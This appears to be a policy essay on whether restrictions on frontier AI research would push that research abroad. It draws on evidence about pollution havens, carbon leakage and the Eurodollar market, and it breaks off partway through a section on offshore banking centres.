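# Would restricted AI research move abroad? Evidence from research flight and regulatory arbitrage

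## What does it mean for research to move to escape a rule?

Regulatory arbitrage means arranging an activity, by place or by legal form, so that a lighter rule applies to it. Shipowners, banks and manufacturers have long done this. In recent years the prospect of such arbitrage has become a standard objection to restricting frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models at a given time and the research that produces them. Critics argue that if one country restricts that research, the work will go on in another, and the first country will have lost an industry without making anyone safer.

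The objection gained practical importance in the autumn of 2026, when American politicians and the head of a leading AI company proposed restricting AI research as well as the sale of products. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with any of six "precursor" traits, the first being the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the sponsors' summary of the bill, also describes a pause on advanced development until a new federal agency is running, and prison terms of up to 20 years. Representative Ro Khanna's planned bill would ban models that improve themselves until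 safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity, according to Stan's *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (2026). It would also require a licence for training and deployment.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asks for less in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He proposes legal "speed limits" on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems repeatedly building better AI systems. The proposed law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model may work on improving the next one, compared with 14 days under Anthropic's own voluntary rule (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*).

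Together, these proposals include the main kinds of restriction at issue: licences, funding limits, bans on training particular systems, and limits on AI-run research, in which AI systems choose, run and interpret most of the experiments. These restrictions would burden a laboratory to very different degrees, so a prediction that research will move may be right for a ban with prison terms but wrong for a two-week wait.

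### The flight objection

Nussbaum (2023), in *Offshore*, makes the case by comparison with offshore finance. In his example, a holding company in Bermuda licenses an algorithm from an Irish firm, runs it in a leased data centre in Brazil on data from a country with weak privacy law, and sends the profits to a shell company in Guernsey. He also draws on shipping, where owners register their vessels in Panama or Liberia to avoid costly safety and labour rules, even though a ship is huge and anyone can track it. According to Human Progress' *Will the US Be a Safe Harbor for AI*, four such registries account for more than half of the world's maritime freight capacity. Nussbaum reasons that if states cannot hold shipowners to their rules, they will do worse with software.

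In United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, Tshilidzi Marwala adds that developers who find one country's safety audits too burdensome may move to a country with fewer, and avoiding safety rules then becomes a competitive advantage. On this view, flight leaves the same research under weaker supervision, which is worse than having had no rule.

A unilateral restriction can also fail without anyone moving. The AI researcher Gary Marcus wants a federal AI agency and sees arguments for a temporary pause, yet he opposes the Sanders–Casar bill. Marcus (2026) wrote in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that a permanent ban by one country is "a guarantee of leaving the US behind". Leavy (2026) made a similar criticism of Amodei's much milder plan in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Amodei accepts part of this reasoning. He calls a pause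 infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Together, these arguments make a strong objection, which is that mobile work goes to places with less oversight, immobile work loses ground to competitors already there, and the restricting state ends up with less influence over a technology that is developed anyway.

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri gives one of the fullest replies in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). He argues against what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win an AI race. He cites OpenAI's warning that regulatory arbitrage will drive development to places with minimal oversight, and the related claim that talent and capital will follow. He replies that rules are less of a burden than companies suggest, and that the places said to have minimal oversight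 have rules too. China has had binding rules for generative AI since 2023, and its mandatory security assessment delayed Baidu's ERNIE Bot by roughly six months. In Britain, firms in the financial regulator's "sandbox", a supervised testing scheme, reached the market 40% faster than by the standard route, and those that completed testing drew 6.6 times as much follow-on investment as peers outside it. Drawing on the legal scholar Anu Bradford's work, Abiri attributes Europe's lag in technology mainly to shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and rigid labour markets.

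That evidence is good against exaggerated complaints about licences and disclosure, but much weaker against the prediction that a ban would cause flight, because none of the rules in question forbade a company's main line of research. The sandbox figure may also overstate the sandbox's effect, since the regulator chose which firms to admit and stronger firms attract more money in any case. Nussbaum's case is limited too, because his Bermuda company uses a finished text model to write election propaganda, which takes far less equipment than training a frontier model. He also grants that the most effective systems of 2023 belonged to large firms with much to lose. The two sides disagree largely about how much work would move and how well it would run after moving.

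### Four responses to a rule

Suppose a new law forbids a laboratory's main project. The laboratory can continue the project in another jurisdiction with the same people, firm or equipment, which is called relocation. A jurisdiction that receives the work because its rules are lighter is a haven. In rival expansion, competitors already abroad do more of the work because the laboratory has stopped. The laboratory might also keep the project where it is and change its ownership, purpose or description on paper until the law no longer applies. Or it can drop the project and reassign its staff and chips to research the law allows.

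Avoiding a rule by changing an activity's legal form is common enough to have its own literature. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) uses "avoision" to mean obeying the letter of a law while defeating its purpose, and gives examples from well outside computing. When the European Union began to regulate genetically modified organisms, seed producers turned to radiation and mutagenic chemicals to produce crops with similar qualities that fell outside the legal definition. Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research. The EU's AI Act also exempts models that developers build and use solely for scientific research. Developers have a clear incentive to stretch this exemption, because compliance may cost up to €400,000 for some systems and a breach can bring a fine of €35 million or 7% of global revenue. *From Linear Risk to Emergent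 Harm* (2025) describes such manoeuvres, which include transferring risk to customers and using similar but less visible practices, as rational adaptation by firms under pressure.

Nussbaum's ships mostly belong under this heading. A ship can change its flag while keeping its owner and trade route. The change does affect safety and wages, but it is poor evidence that a laboratory would move its people and machines abroad.

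Leakage is the share of the activity suppressed at home that reappears elsewhere because of the rule. Only relocation and rival expansion count as leakage. Work that continues at home under a new label was never suppressed. It continues because the rule was poorly drafted or enforced, and a legislature can fix that without any foreign government's help. Work that a laboratory gives up and nobody else takes on is the reduction the rule was meant to achieve.

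Summarising their article *AI regulation* (2025), Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold model regulation as a sequence of moves. A government regulates, companies comply or evade, and the government either tolerates the evasion or stiffens enforcement, for example by extending its law abroad. Companies may also withdraw from the market, as Google and Meta did in China. The model has four possible international outcomes: many local regimes that tolerate some arbitrage, harmonised rules, one powerful jurisdiction setting the standard for all, or a fragmented world of separate national systems. Lancieri and colleagues expect fragmentation, with selective cooperation. Their model suits rules on products, where a company's strongest threat is to stop selling. A restriction on research instead affects where research is done, which a company can decide separately from where it sells. It can leave a market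 without moving any researchers, or move them and keep selling in the country they left. Rival expansion is not one of the regulated company's choices, because others carry it out.

A state's remedies depend on whether its restrictions cause work to relocate or cause a foreign rival to grow. When work relocates, the restricting state often keeps some hold over the people and firms involved, who may be its citizens, raise money from its investors or sell to its consumers. It can write an extraterritorial rule, one that applies to conduct outside its borders, or bargain with the likely havens. The United States has much less leverage over a Chinese laboratory that grows because an American one has stopped. It can withhold inputs or seek an agreement with Beijing, and the 2026 proposals include both. Sanders and Casar, like Khanna, pair their domestic bans with export controls and international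 agreements. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) sets out steps that run from commitments by one company, through coordination among democracies, to coordination with authoritarian governments. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei also used the essay to urge Washington to keep powerful chips and the machines that make them out of Chinese hands, act against smugglers, and stop Chinese users from renting computing power in other countries. Beijing's hostile response suggests that the controls that slow a rival may also make it less willing to sign an agreement.

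### A measure of leakage

A simple formula keeps the two channels apart. Let m be the share of the restricted work that relocates, q the productivity of that work abroad relative to home, and r the rival expansion as a share of the restricted work. Leakage is then

L = m × q + r

In a hypothetical case, 30% of the restricted work relocates (m = 0.3) and runs at 60% of its former productivity because it lacks chips, colleagues or suppliers (q = 0.6). Rivals abroad expand by 10% of the restricted amount (r = 0.1). Leakage is then 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.28, so 72% of the reduction remains.

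Flight can therefore be visible and damaging to the country that loses the research while most of the restriction's effect remains. Even if all the work relocated, the same values of q and r would give L = 0.7, so 30% of the reduction would remain. The rule would increase the world total only if L exceeded 1. With m and q as in the example, rivals would have to expand their work by an amount greater than 82% of everything the rule had stopped.

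"Restricted work" here means work that the rule stops at home. If a law covers 100 units of research and 20 of them continue at home under another legal form, the law has stopped 80, and m and r are shares of those 80. With leakage of 0.28, the net reduction would be about 58 units. A badly drafted law can therefore lose much of its effect even if no research moves abroad.

The formula also leaves out how dangerous the work is, which is Marwala's concern. If each unit of research abroad carried w times the risk of a unit at home, the restriction would still lower total risk as long as w × L stayed below 1. In the illustrative case, work abroad would have to be about 3.6 times as dangerous to cancel the benefit. A laboratory that moves may do badly at first and recover as it hires and builds, and rivals need time to expand, so low leakage in the first year is weak evidence about leakage in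 the fifth.

### What would have happened anyway

Leakage includes only foreign activity that exists because of the rule. Measuring it requires an estimate of what would have happened abroad without the rule, which a count of foreign laboratories after the rule took effect does not provide.

The performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 9.26% in January 2024 to 1.70% in February 2025, according to Stanford University AI Index figures cited by Abiri. No American law banned frontier research during those months. If Congress had passed such a ban in January 2024, the same narrowing would have been easy to mistake for overwhelming proof that the ban had caused rivals to expand. Only growth that the rule adds counts toward r, so growth already under way belongs to the baseline.

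Digital tokens are a harder case. *Regulatory Migration to Europe* (2026) concerns initial coin offerings, in which issuers raise money by selling tokens and can do so from almost anywhere. In July 2017 the American securities regulator warned in its DAO Report that such sales could fall under securities law. A jump in European offerings after that date would be consistent with issuers moving to escape American rules, especially since no Europe-wide rule changed at the same time. But a jump could also reflect the worldwide boom in token sales that year, or China's ban on them that September, which gave issuers another reason to look to Europe.

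Researchers can better judge whether a rule caused research to move by comparing trends before and after it, or by comparing the restricted field with a similar unrestricted one. They can also trace named people and firms across the border, though this shows only relocation and misses the growth of foreign rivals. Threats to leave are at most evidence of intentions. Measured movement can also understate a rule's effect, because firms that expect a rule may leave before it takes effect, and firms that expect its repeal may wait.

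### What to compare across cases

Polluting industry, banking, stem-cell science, virus research and banned biomedicine all differ from AI, so they are useful comparisons only if we know which differences matter. Five features directly affect the terms of the formula.

Fixed equipment is the easiest factor to observe. Work that depends on a costly building or machine is slow to relocate unless the haven has a similar one sitting unused. Agglomeration, the advantage of working near others in the same field, lowers m because fewer researchers want to leave, and lowers q because those who do leave work less well away from their colleagues.

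r depends most on existing capacity abroad. Skilled competitors who already have the equipment and money to do the restricted work can respond within months. If there are none, rivals must first train people and build laboratories, which gives the restricting state time to negotiate.

Restrictions vary in strength. If a government limits only public funding, scientists can continue the work at home with private money, which they can't do under a ban. Evidence from funding limits may therefore understate the pressure to leave under a ban. A waiting period of a few weeks, on the other hand, could cost a company less than any move would.

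The last feature is the home state's reach beyond its borders. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) raises the concern that Britain's relatively small market could expose it to regulatory flight, since a company can do without British customers. A state with a very large market, or with control over an essential supply, can impose conditions that still apply after a company moves. Some opponents of the flight objection therefore argue that American laboratories could not really leave.

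## Do factories move when pollution rules tighten?

Environmental rules began to impose substantial costs on American manufacturers in the 1970s, and since the 1980s economists have tried to measure whether factories leave because of them. The question became political in the early 1990s, when the North American Free Trade Agreement put tightly regulated American and Canadian firms in direct competition with Mexican firms. Critics predicted an environmental disaster in Mexico and heavy job losses in the United States and Canada. Taylor (2004), in *Unbundling the Pollution Haven Hypothesis*, points out that research on such predictions sometimes confused two claims.

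A pollution haven effect occurs if, with everything else held fixed, tighter regulation reduces a country's exports of dirty goods or increases its imports of them. Some researchers apply the same idea to investment and new plants. The pollution haven hypothesis is the much stronger claim that when trade barriers fall, dirty industry will shift from strict countries to lax ones. For that to happen, regulation has to outweigh wages, capital, raw materials and everything else that influences where dirty industry locates.

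The hypothesis comes from a model that Taylor and Brian Copeland published in 1994. In the model, a rich North and a poor South differ only in their people's skills, and therefore in income. Richer people want a cleaner environment, so the North regulates pollution more tightly. Once the two regions trade, dirty production moves south, and total pollution rises because the dirtiest industries end up under the weaker standards. The model gives this result because it leaves out every other reason to trade. When Copeland and Taylor added other differences between countries, such as population density, the pollution haven effect remained but the hypothesis could fail. The effect is therefore necessary but not sufficient for the hypothesis to hold.

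The objection that AI restrictions would drive research abroad depends on something close to the pollution haven hypothesis, because it implies that a rule would determine where laboratories work. Evidence that a country loses some business when it tightens its rules is far from enough to show this.

### Why early studies found so little

For years most studies found no significant pollution haven effect. The usual explanation was that pollution control is cheap. In the American data used in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect* (Levinson and Taylor, 2008), the average manufacturing sector spent 1.22% of its value added on pollution control, with sectors ranging from 0.025% for periodicals to 11.8% for primary nonferrous metals. Differences in wages or transport costs can easily mask a difference of a percent or so.

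Low costs can explain why the effect is small, but not why a few studies found that industries with high pollution costs were leading exporters. Levinson and Taylor argue that such results arise because trade also changes the costs that researchers measure. Suppose a sector makes two products in equal amounts. Makers of the dirty product spend 10% of value added on pollution control and makers of the clean one spend 2%, so the sector's average is 6%. A stricter rule then drives production of the dirty product abroad. Imports rise, while the sector's measured cost falls to little more than 2%. A researcher who compares sectors will see low pollution costs alongside high imports, and may conclude that strict rules do not harm trade.

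Natural advantages complicate the comparison further. Canada's resources suit dirty industries such as pulp, while Mexico's labour suits cleaner ones. Factories also worsen the air, which can lead regulators to tighten the rules, so data from a single point in time show strict rules in places with many factories.

Levinson and Taylor studied American trade with Mexico and Canada in about 130 manufacturing sectors from 1977 to 1986. For each sector i in each year t, they estimated

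N_it = a × θ_it + b × T_it + c_i + d_t + e_it

N is net imports as a share of the American sector's shipments, θ is pollution costs as a share of value added, and T is the tariff. There is a constant c for each sector and a constant d for each year, and e is the error. Because c absorbs whatever stays fixed about a sector, such as its dependence on ore or timber, the coefficient a reflects how changes in pollution costs are associated with changes in net imports.

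This still leaves the feedback from trade to measured costs. To remove it, Levinson and Taylor needed an instrument, a source of variation in pollution costs that did not come from a sector's own trade. American states set much of the country's environmental policy, and different industries cluster in different states. Levinson and Taylor therefore predicted each sector's costs from residents' incomes and other sectors' pollution in the states where the sector operated in 1977. A state may tighten its rules because its residents have grown richer or its other factories dirtier, and neither has much to do with the foreign competitors of, say, its pulp mills.

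With the instruments, each 1% rise in a sector's pollution costs raised net imports from Mexico by 0.4% and from Canada by 0.6%, compared with 0.2% and 0.4% without them. Over the decade, pollution costs in the average sector rose by 0.64 percentage points of value added. That increase accounted for about $14 million a year in extra net imports from Mexico and $79 million from Canada, or roughly 10% of the growth in trade. The combined $93 million is about 0.6% of the average sector's annual shipments of $15.6 billion, so the rules noticeably affected trade, but nearly all production stayed where it was.

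The direction of this result is more certain than its size. Every set of instruments failed a standard statistical test of whether they are valid together, so some of them may be related to trade in other ways. Every version of the method that Levinson and Taylor tried gave a positive effect, but the highest estimate for Mexico was nearly four times the lowest.

Their data also illustrate Taylor's distinction between the effect and the hypothesis. Net imports rose faster in sectors whose pollution costs rose faster, which is the effect. But the United States still tended to import its cleaner goods from Mexico and its dirtier ones from Canada, the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts.

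*Pollution Havens* (2022) lists four studies of American trade, including Levinson and Taylor's, that found higher net imports after stricter environmental policy. It adds that none of them examined how or where the policy changed foreign production. Net imports can rise because an American firm opens a plant in Mexico or because a Mexican competitor adds a shift, so these studies do not show whether American firms moved production or foreign rivals expanded theirs.

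### Where firms build new plants

Studies of plant location come closer to observing movement. Shadbegian and Wolverton (2010), in *Location Decisions of U.S. Polluting Plants*, describe how the findings changed once researchers followed the same places over time. U.S. law sets stricter rules for factories in counties whose air fails national standards, so rules can differ greatly within a state. Becker and Henderson followed four heavily polluting industries from 1967 to 1992 and found that counties failing the ozone standard attracted 26–45% fewer new plants. List, McHone and Millimet studied existing plants relocating within New York State and found that the flow of plants into a county dropped by more than half when it began to fail the standard.

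These effects are large, but firms had easy alternatives. A firm that avoids one New York county can build in another under the same legal system, with the same currency and many of the same customers. The figures indicate how strongly location responds to a rule when moving is easy, not what share of industry would leave the country.

Jeppesen, List and Folmer (2002), in *Environmental Regulations and New Plant Location Decisions*, pooled more than 365 estimates from 11 studies and found that a study's result depended heavily on its method. According to Shadbegian and Wolverton, the estimated effect of regulation was stronger in studies that followed places over time and in those that measured rules by county instead of by state. Jeppesen and colleagues thought the field needed more research before anyone could draw robust conclusions about capital flows.

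Rezza (2015), in *A meta-analysis of FDI and environmental regulations*, did the same for published and unpublished work on foreign direct investment, in which firms set up or buy into businesses abroad. Studies were more likely to support the pollution haven hypothesis if they counted new plants or used government spending to measure how strict the rules were. The first result is plausible because totals for foreign investment include mergers that move no factory. Surprisingly, studies that focused on dirty industries or developing countries were hardly more likely to find support. If flight to poor countries with lax rules were common, one would expect those studies to find support most often.

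Agglomeration, the tendency of firms to build near other firms, can also hide the effect of pollution rules. In *Agglomeration Effects in Foreign Direct Investment and the Pollution Haven Hypothesis*, Wagner and Timmins (2008) compared where German manufacturers in six industries invested abroad, using a survey of business executives to measure how strict each country's rules were. At first, chemical firms appeared to invest slightly more in strict countries, though the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Once Wagner and Timmins accounted for the stock of foreign investment already in each country, as a stand-in for agglomeration, strict rules significantly reduced chemical investment. Chemical firms prefer to build where there is already industry, and the countries with the most industry often have strict rules. If a study leaves out agglomeration, strict rules can therefore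 appear to attract investment or have no effect on it.

In their preferred estimate, Wagner and Timmins also used electrical equipment, a clean industry, as a comparison. They estimated that a country that relaxed its rules by one standard deviation, about the difference between Austria and Slovakia, would gain chemical investment worth two-thirds of a standard deviation of the annual flow. This effect is substantial, but two other dirty industries, primary metals and paper, did not show it. The chemical estimate also shrank and lost statistical significance when Wagner and Timmins looked only at developing countries.

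### Which industries can move

Wagner and Timmins suspect that metals and paper stayed put because they are hard to move. Ederington, Levinson and Minier (2005) had already tested that idea in *Footloose and Pollution-Free*, using data on 382 American manufacturing industries from 1978 to 1992. They estimated that, on average, a 20% rise in an industry's pollution costs increased its net imports by less than 1%, a statistically insignificant effect. They then measured three obstacles to moving: the cost of shipping the product, the value of the industry's buildings and structures relative to its output, and how tightly the industry clustered geographically.

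| Type of industry | Rise in net imports after a 20% rise in pollution costs |
|---|---|
| Hard to move (top fifth on all three obstacles) | about 0.8% |
| Typical (median on all three) | about 4% |
| Easy to move (bottom fifth on all three) | about 6.4% |

The easiest industries to move were eight times as responsive as the hardest. Buildings and structures explained most of the difference. Clustering had no significant effect of its own, but Ederington and colleagues used a rough index to measure it, because an industry can cluster near a raw material and still be able to move abroad.

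In the same study, Ederington and colleagues tested the belief that factories rarely move because complying with pollution rules costs little. If that were the reason, industries with high pollution costs should respond more strongly to each further increase, but if anything they responded less. The difference nearly disappeared once the researchers accounted for how easily industries can move, which suggests that heavy polluters respond less because they are tied to their sites. Building-paper and board mills, for instance, have some of the highest plant costs, and they also had some of the largest increases in pollution costs in Levinson and Taylor's data.

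The test concerned the response to each additional point of cost, so a rule that adds ten points will still normally shift more trade than a rule that adds one. Levinson and Taylor looked at the 20 sectors whose pollution costs had risen most, by 2.7 percentage points on average. Using their lower, uncorrected estimates, they made a rough calculation that the increase accounted for about $302 million a year in net imports from Canada, equal to half the growth in those sectors' trade with Canada. They warn that an average response may not hold for such extreme cases.

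### Carbon leakage in Europe

The European Union's Emissions Trading System, which began in 2005, requires power stations and heavy industry to hold permits for the carbon dioxide they emit. The EU limits the total number of permits, and firms can trade them. Carbon leakage is the increase in emissions that such a policy causes outside the regulated area. Economists usually express it as a percentage of the reduction inside. This percentage is the closest published counterpart to the leakage rate L that the first section defined for research.

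*Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviews 64 studies of trading systems around the world. Leakage averaged 27% in economic models, with estimates from −8% to 90%. (The rate can be negative if, for example, cleaner technology spreads abroad.) Studies of firms' actual behavior found less leakage. Pooled results were indistinguishable from zero both for trade in goods and for firms shifting emissions to their own subsidiaries. But four studies of European and Chinese systems together showed a clear shift of investment away from regulated areas. Their measure, which includes counts of new subsidiaries, can't be converted into a leakage rate.

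*Environmental policy and investment location* (D'Arcangelo and Galeotti, 2025) estimates how a country's carbon price changes the probability that a firm puts productive capacity there. According to Chen and colleagues, an earlier version of the paper found that polluting industries shifted investment but that overall leakage was small.

Research on multinational companies has reached conflicting results. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2022) examined the emissions that 1,122 companies reported by region between 2007 and 2014. It found no sign that the 261 companies covered by the EU's emissions trading system had moved emissions out of Europe. *Carbon Leakage to Developing Countries* (Känzig, Marenz and Olbert, 2024) mapped emissions around almost 16,000 African subsidiaries of multinationals. After France introduced a carbon tax in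 2014 and Germany did not, emissions near French-owned subsidiaries rose about 2.4% more than near German-owned ones. Firms with greater exposure to European carbon prices also cut investment in Europe while their worldwide investment stayed about the same, which suggests that they moved some of it abroad. Both studies may be right, because a rise of 2% around African sites could easily be too small to show up in a company's regional totals. That rise is also a percentage of African emissions, so it gives little indication of what share of Europe's reduction moved abroad.

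*How different climate policies affect carbon leakage through trade* (Hemmerlé, Kruse and Pisu, 2025) estimated leakage rates using data on 14 manufacturing sectors in 49 countries from 2000 to 2020. The median rate across pairs of countries and sectors was about 3%, but the mean was 14% because some pairs had far higher rates than the rest. Rates were highest in small open economies and in emission-intensive sectors such as basic metals.

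Europe's low figures partly reflect a lenient policy. Governments gave away 95% of the permits in the system's first phase, and most of the studies that Chen and colleagues reviewed cover years when vulnerable industries still received generous free allocations. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, likewise describes the system's early effects on competitiveness as generally modest. But the price alone does not explain leakage. China's regional pilot schemes caused firms to shift investment at an average price of only $5 a tonne. A Chinese firm could avoid a pilot scheme by investing in another province, which is presumably much easier than leaving the country.

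Leakage can happen without any plant moving, as it has with electricity in the United States. When a group of north-eastern states capped emissions from their power stations, buyers there imported more power from gas plants in neighbouring states. This rival expansion was quick because those plants were already on the same grid and had spare capacity to run for longer. For California's scheme, Chen and colleagues cite a model estimate of 45% leakage.

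The EU's main new measure against leakage is a charge on imports, called the carbon border adjustment mechanism. It covers iron, steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity, and took full effect on 1 January 2026, according to Hungarian Conservative's *Addressing Carbon Leakage in the EU*. Foreign producers that sell these goods in Europe now gain less from lax rules at home. In the models that Chen and colleagues reviewed, border charges of this kind lower leakage by about 8 percentage points. They remove only part of it, partly because a charge on imports cannot protect European firms' sales in other markets. Wider participation can reduce leakage more. One of the models predicts that leakage through lost competitiveness would fall from 28% to 3% if China joined Europe's effort.

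### From factories to laboratories

Restrictions on AI research could have the same delayed effect on investment. A laboratory might keep its present staff and buildings at home but put its next site abroad, so a count of departures would show little for several years. A border charge, which customs officers can apply to steel by weighing it, would be hard to apply to AI research because they cannot easily identify the foreign research behind an online service.

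Carbon policy can also cause leakage through prices. When regulated countries burn less coal and oil, the world price falls and other countries burn more. Similarly, if American laboratories stopped buying chips for a banned kind of training, chips might become cheaper for laboratories elsewhere, unless export controls prevented those laboratories from buying them.

The average effects in this literature come mostly from rules that added a percent or two to a factory's costs. They are a reasonable guide to how AI companies would respond to reporting duties or a short waiting period, but a poor guide to a ban, which leaves a laboratory no lawful way to continue the work at home at any price. Mobility will also vary within AI, because experiments on small models do not tie a company to a data centre as frontier training does.

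Suppose 90% of the restricted research depends on large data centres and 5% of it leaves, while the other 10% needs little equipment and 80% of it leaves. Only 12.5% of the total would move. If the small-scale work were the most dangerous part, that low average would hide the rule's failure where it mattered most.

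## How have banks moved business out of reach of rules?

A bank can move a deposit abroad by recording it at a foreign branch, which requires no new building and sometimes no new staff. Banking therefore shows what can happen when a business doesn't face the obstacles that keep a paper mill in place. The best-known case is the Eurodollar market.

### The Eurodollar market

A Eurodollar is a US dollar deposit at a bank office outside the United States. The name dates from when European banks held nearly all such deposits and has nothing to do with the euro. If a German exporter deposits $1 million in London instead of New York, the London bank owes the exporter the money and keeps a dollar balance at an American bank to make payments. Little has physically changed, but American banking rules no longer apply to the exporter's deposit.

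American rules gave depositors and banks good reasons to go elsewhere. Since the 1930s, Regulation Q had limited the interest that banks could pay on savings and time deposits. When credit was tight in the 1960s, the limits kept American deposit rates below those abroad. Banks also had to hold part of their deposits as reserves that earned no interest. In 1963 Washington proposed a tax on foreign securities sold to Americans, the Interest Equalization Tax, which made it more expensive for foreigners to raise money in New York. It later asked American banks to limit their foreign lending. According to *International Banking Facilities Have Improved The Competitive Position Of Banks* (1984), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditors, those voluntary limits did not cover the banks' overseas branches.

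American rules were only one cause of the Eurodollar market's growth. From 1949 the new Communist government in China disguised its dollar earnings by placing them with a Soviet-owned bank in Paris, and Soviet banks soon began to disguise their own dollars because they feared Washington would block them. *Bretton Woods and the Growth of the Eurodollar Market* (Restrepo-Echavarría and Grittayaphong, 2022) describes a more commercial motive. In the mid-1950s Midland Bank in London offered 1.875% on 30-day dollar deposits, more than Regulation Q allowed an American bank to pay. It exchanged the dollars for pounds and agreed to buy dollars back later at a premium of 2.125%. Midland therefore paid 4% for the pounds, less than the Bank of England's rate of 4.5%. In 1957 the British government stopped London banks from using sterling to finance trade between other countries, and the banks turned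 to dollars to keep that business.

British authorities restricted credit in sterling but left banks relatively free to borrow and lend in other currencies. Schenk (1998), in *The Origins of the Eurodollar Market in London*, identifies this combination as London's main advantage. Other governments had little reason to be stricter. Goodfriend (1998), in *Eurodollars*, points out that a host country that regulated the business would drive it away and lose income, tax revenue and jobs. In Europe, only West Germany applied its domestic monetary rules to banks' foreign-currency dealings with non-residents.

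According to GAO, the short-term dollar assets of banks in nine countries outside the United States grew from $9.3 billion in September 1963 to $53 billion at the end of 1969, or 32% a year. Banks in the United States held short-term foreign dollar assets equal to 52% of that total at the start and 17% at the end. These figures imply that business done in the United States almost doubled, from about $5 billion to $9 billion, while business abroad grew nearly sixfold, so the United States mostly lost growth rather than existing business.

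American banks did much of the business abroad themselves. Between the end of 1964 and the end of 1970, the number with overseas branches rose from 11 to 79, and those branches' assets grew from $6.9 billion to $52.6 billion. Some of this growth would have happened anyway, because European countries had made their currencies convertible for trade in 1958 and 1959, and investors wanted to spread their money across countries. But GAO concludes that the market's main appeal was freedom from monetary regulation and capital controls.

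### What a reserve requirement costs

Resler (1979), in *Does Eurodollar Borrowing Improve the Dollar's Exchange Value?*, gives a formula for the cost of a deposit to a bank:

C = i / (1 − r)

Here i is the interest rate the bank pays, r is the share of the deposit it must keep as reserves, and C is the cost of each dollar it can lend.

Suppose the interest rate is 10% and the reserve requirement is 8%. A bank in New York that takes a deposit of $100 million must set aside $8 million, which earns nothing, and can lend $92 million. It still owes $10 million a year in interest, so the money it lends costs 10 / 0.92 = 10.87%. An offshore branch with no reserve requirement can lend nearly the whole $100 million at a cost of about 10%. If the branch shares the saving of about 0.87 percentage points by paying the depositor 10.4%, both the bank and the depositor do better than in New York.

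The gap also depends on interest rates. At a rate of 3%, the same requirement costs the bank only 0.26 percentage points. High interest rates in the 1970s therefore made it more profitable to book deposits offshore, even where the requirement had not changed.

Resler's data from 1978 and 1979 show that even a small difference in borrowing costs could matter. In August 1978 the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, removed the reserve requirement on money that banks borrowed from their foreign branches. In November it raised the requirement on large certificates of deposit from 6% to 8%. For most of the first half of 1979, these certificates cost banks about 0.3 percentage points more than Eurodollar borrowing. Between January and July, the total value of large certificates fell by about $17 billion, or 17%, while American banks' debts to their foreign branches rose by $17.4 billion.

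If depositors or banks were switching from one to the other, as Resler thinks likely, leakage was close to 100%. The matching totals do not prove this, because nobody traced individual deposits. The result is still very different from that of the factory studies, in which nearly all production stayed where it was. The banks also brought the money straight back to the United States, which makes this an unusual kind of flight.

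### How the United States replied

The US government won business back mainly by dropping the rules. It eased the interest ceilings on deposits of $100,000 or more in 1970, removed them in 1973, and ended its capital controls in 1974. These steps stopped the decline. At the end of 1974, banks in the United States held foreign dollar assets equal to 18% of those held by banks elsewhere, and by September 1981 the figure had risen to 27%.

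In 1978 and 1979 the Federal Reserve also discussed joint reserve requirements on Eurocurrency deposits (deposits outside the currency's home country) with the central banks of the other large economies. Carswell writes in *International banking and bank regulation in the U.S* that the idea met with little enthusiasm in Europe and led to nothing tangible. Goodfriend doubts that even a large group of countries could have made such a plan work, because any country that stayed out could have taken the business.

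In December 1981 the Federal Reserve allowed banks to open international banking facilities in the United States. A facility was a separate set of accounts inside an existing bank, free of reserve requirements, interest ceilings and deposit insurance charges. It could do business with foreign residents but hardly any with Americans. Foreign companies had to leave their deposits for at least two working days and make transactions of at least $100,000. Borrowers could not use the loans inside the United States. These conditions kept the exempt business separate from the domestic money market, much as Britain had separated dollars from sterling.

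By June 1983, foreign dollar assets held in the United States had risen from 27% to 45% of those held elsewhere. GAO attributes the increase to the new international banking facilities, based on a statistical analysis. The facilities had no measurable effect on the worldwide volume of international banking. *International Banking Facilities* (Chrystal, 1984) likewise finds that almost all of their business had moved from other places. In the facilities' first two months, American banks' branches in the Bahamas and the Cayman Islands reduced their claims on unrelated foreigners by $23.3 billion.

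The Federal Reserve's later decision, in 2020, to abolish its remaining reserve requirements may have had a similar effect. According to *Who Is Borrowing and Lending in the Eurodollar and Selected Deposit Markets?* (2024), an article on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, overnight deposits booked onshore rose from about half of the combined onshore and Eurodollar volume in 2019 to 85% since 2022. The article also mentions other causes. Rules adopted after the 2008 financial crisis encouraged banks to close offshore branches, and reserve requirements had already become less of a burden.

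A government can bring banking home this way because it usually wants the banking and objects only to some of its risks. But if it restricts a kind of AI research because it thinks the research itself is dangerous, legalising that research to bring it home would allow the work it wanted to prevent.

### Offshore centres and shadow banks

The $23.3 billion could leave the Caribbean in two months because so little of the work was done there. Offshore centres are places, often small countries, that attract foreign banking business with low taxes and light rules. Many of the bank branches in the Caribbean centres were little more than name plates. Staff in the United States arranged the deposits and loans, then assigned them to the branch in its books. According to the San Francisco Fed, the banks kept those books at their head offices. Banks in London also booked deposits in Nassau or the Cayman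 Islands for tax reasons.

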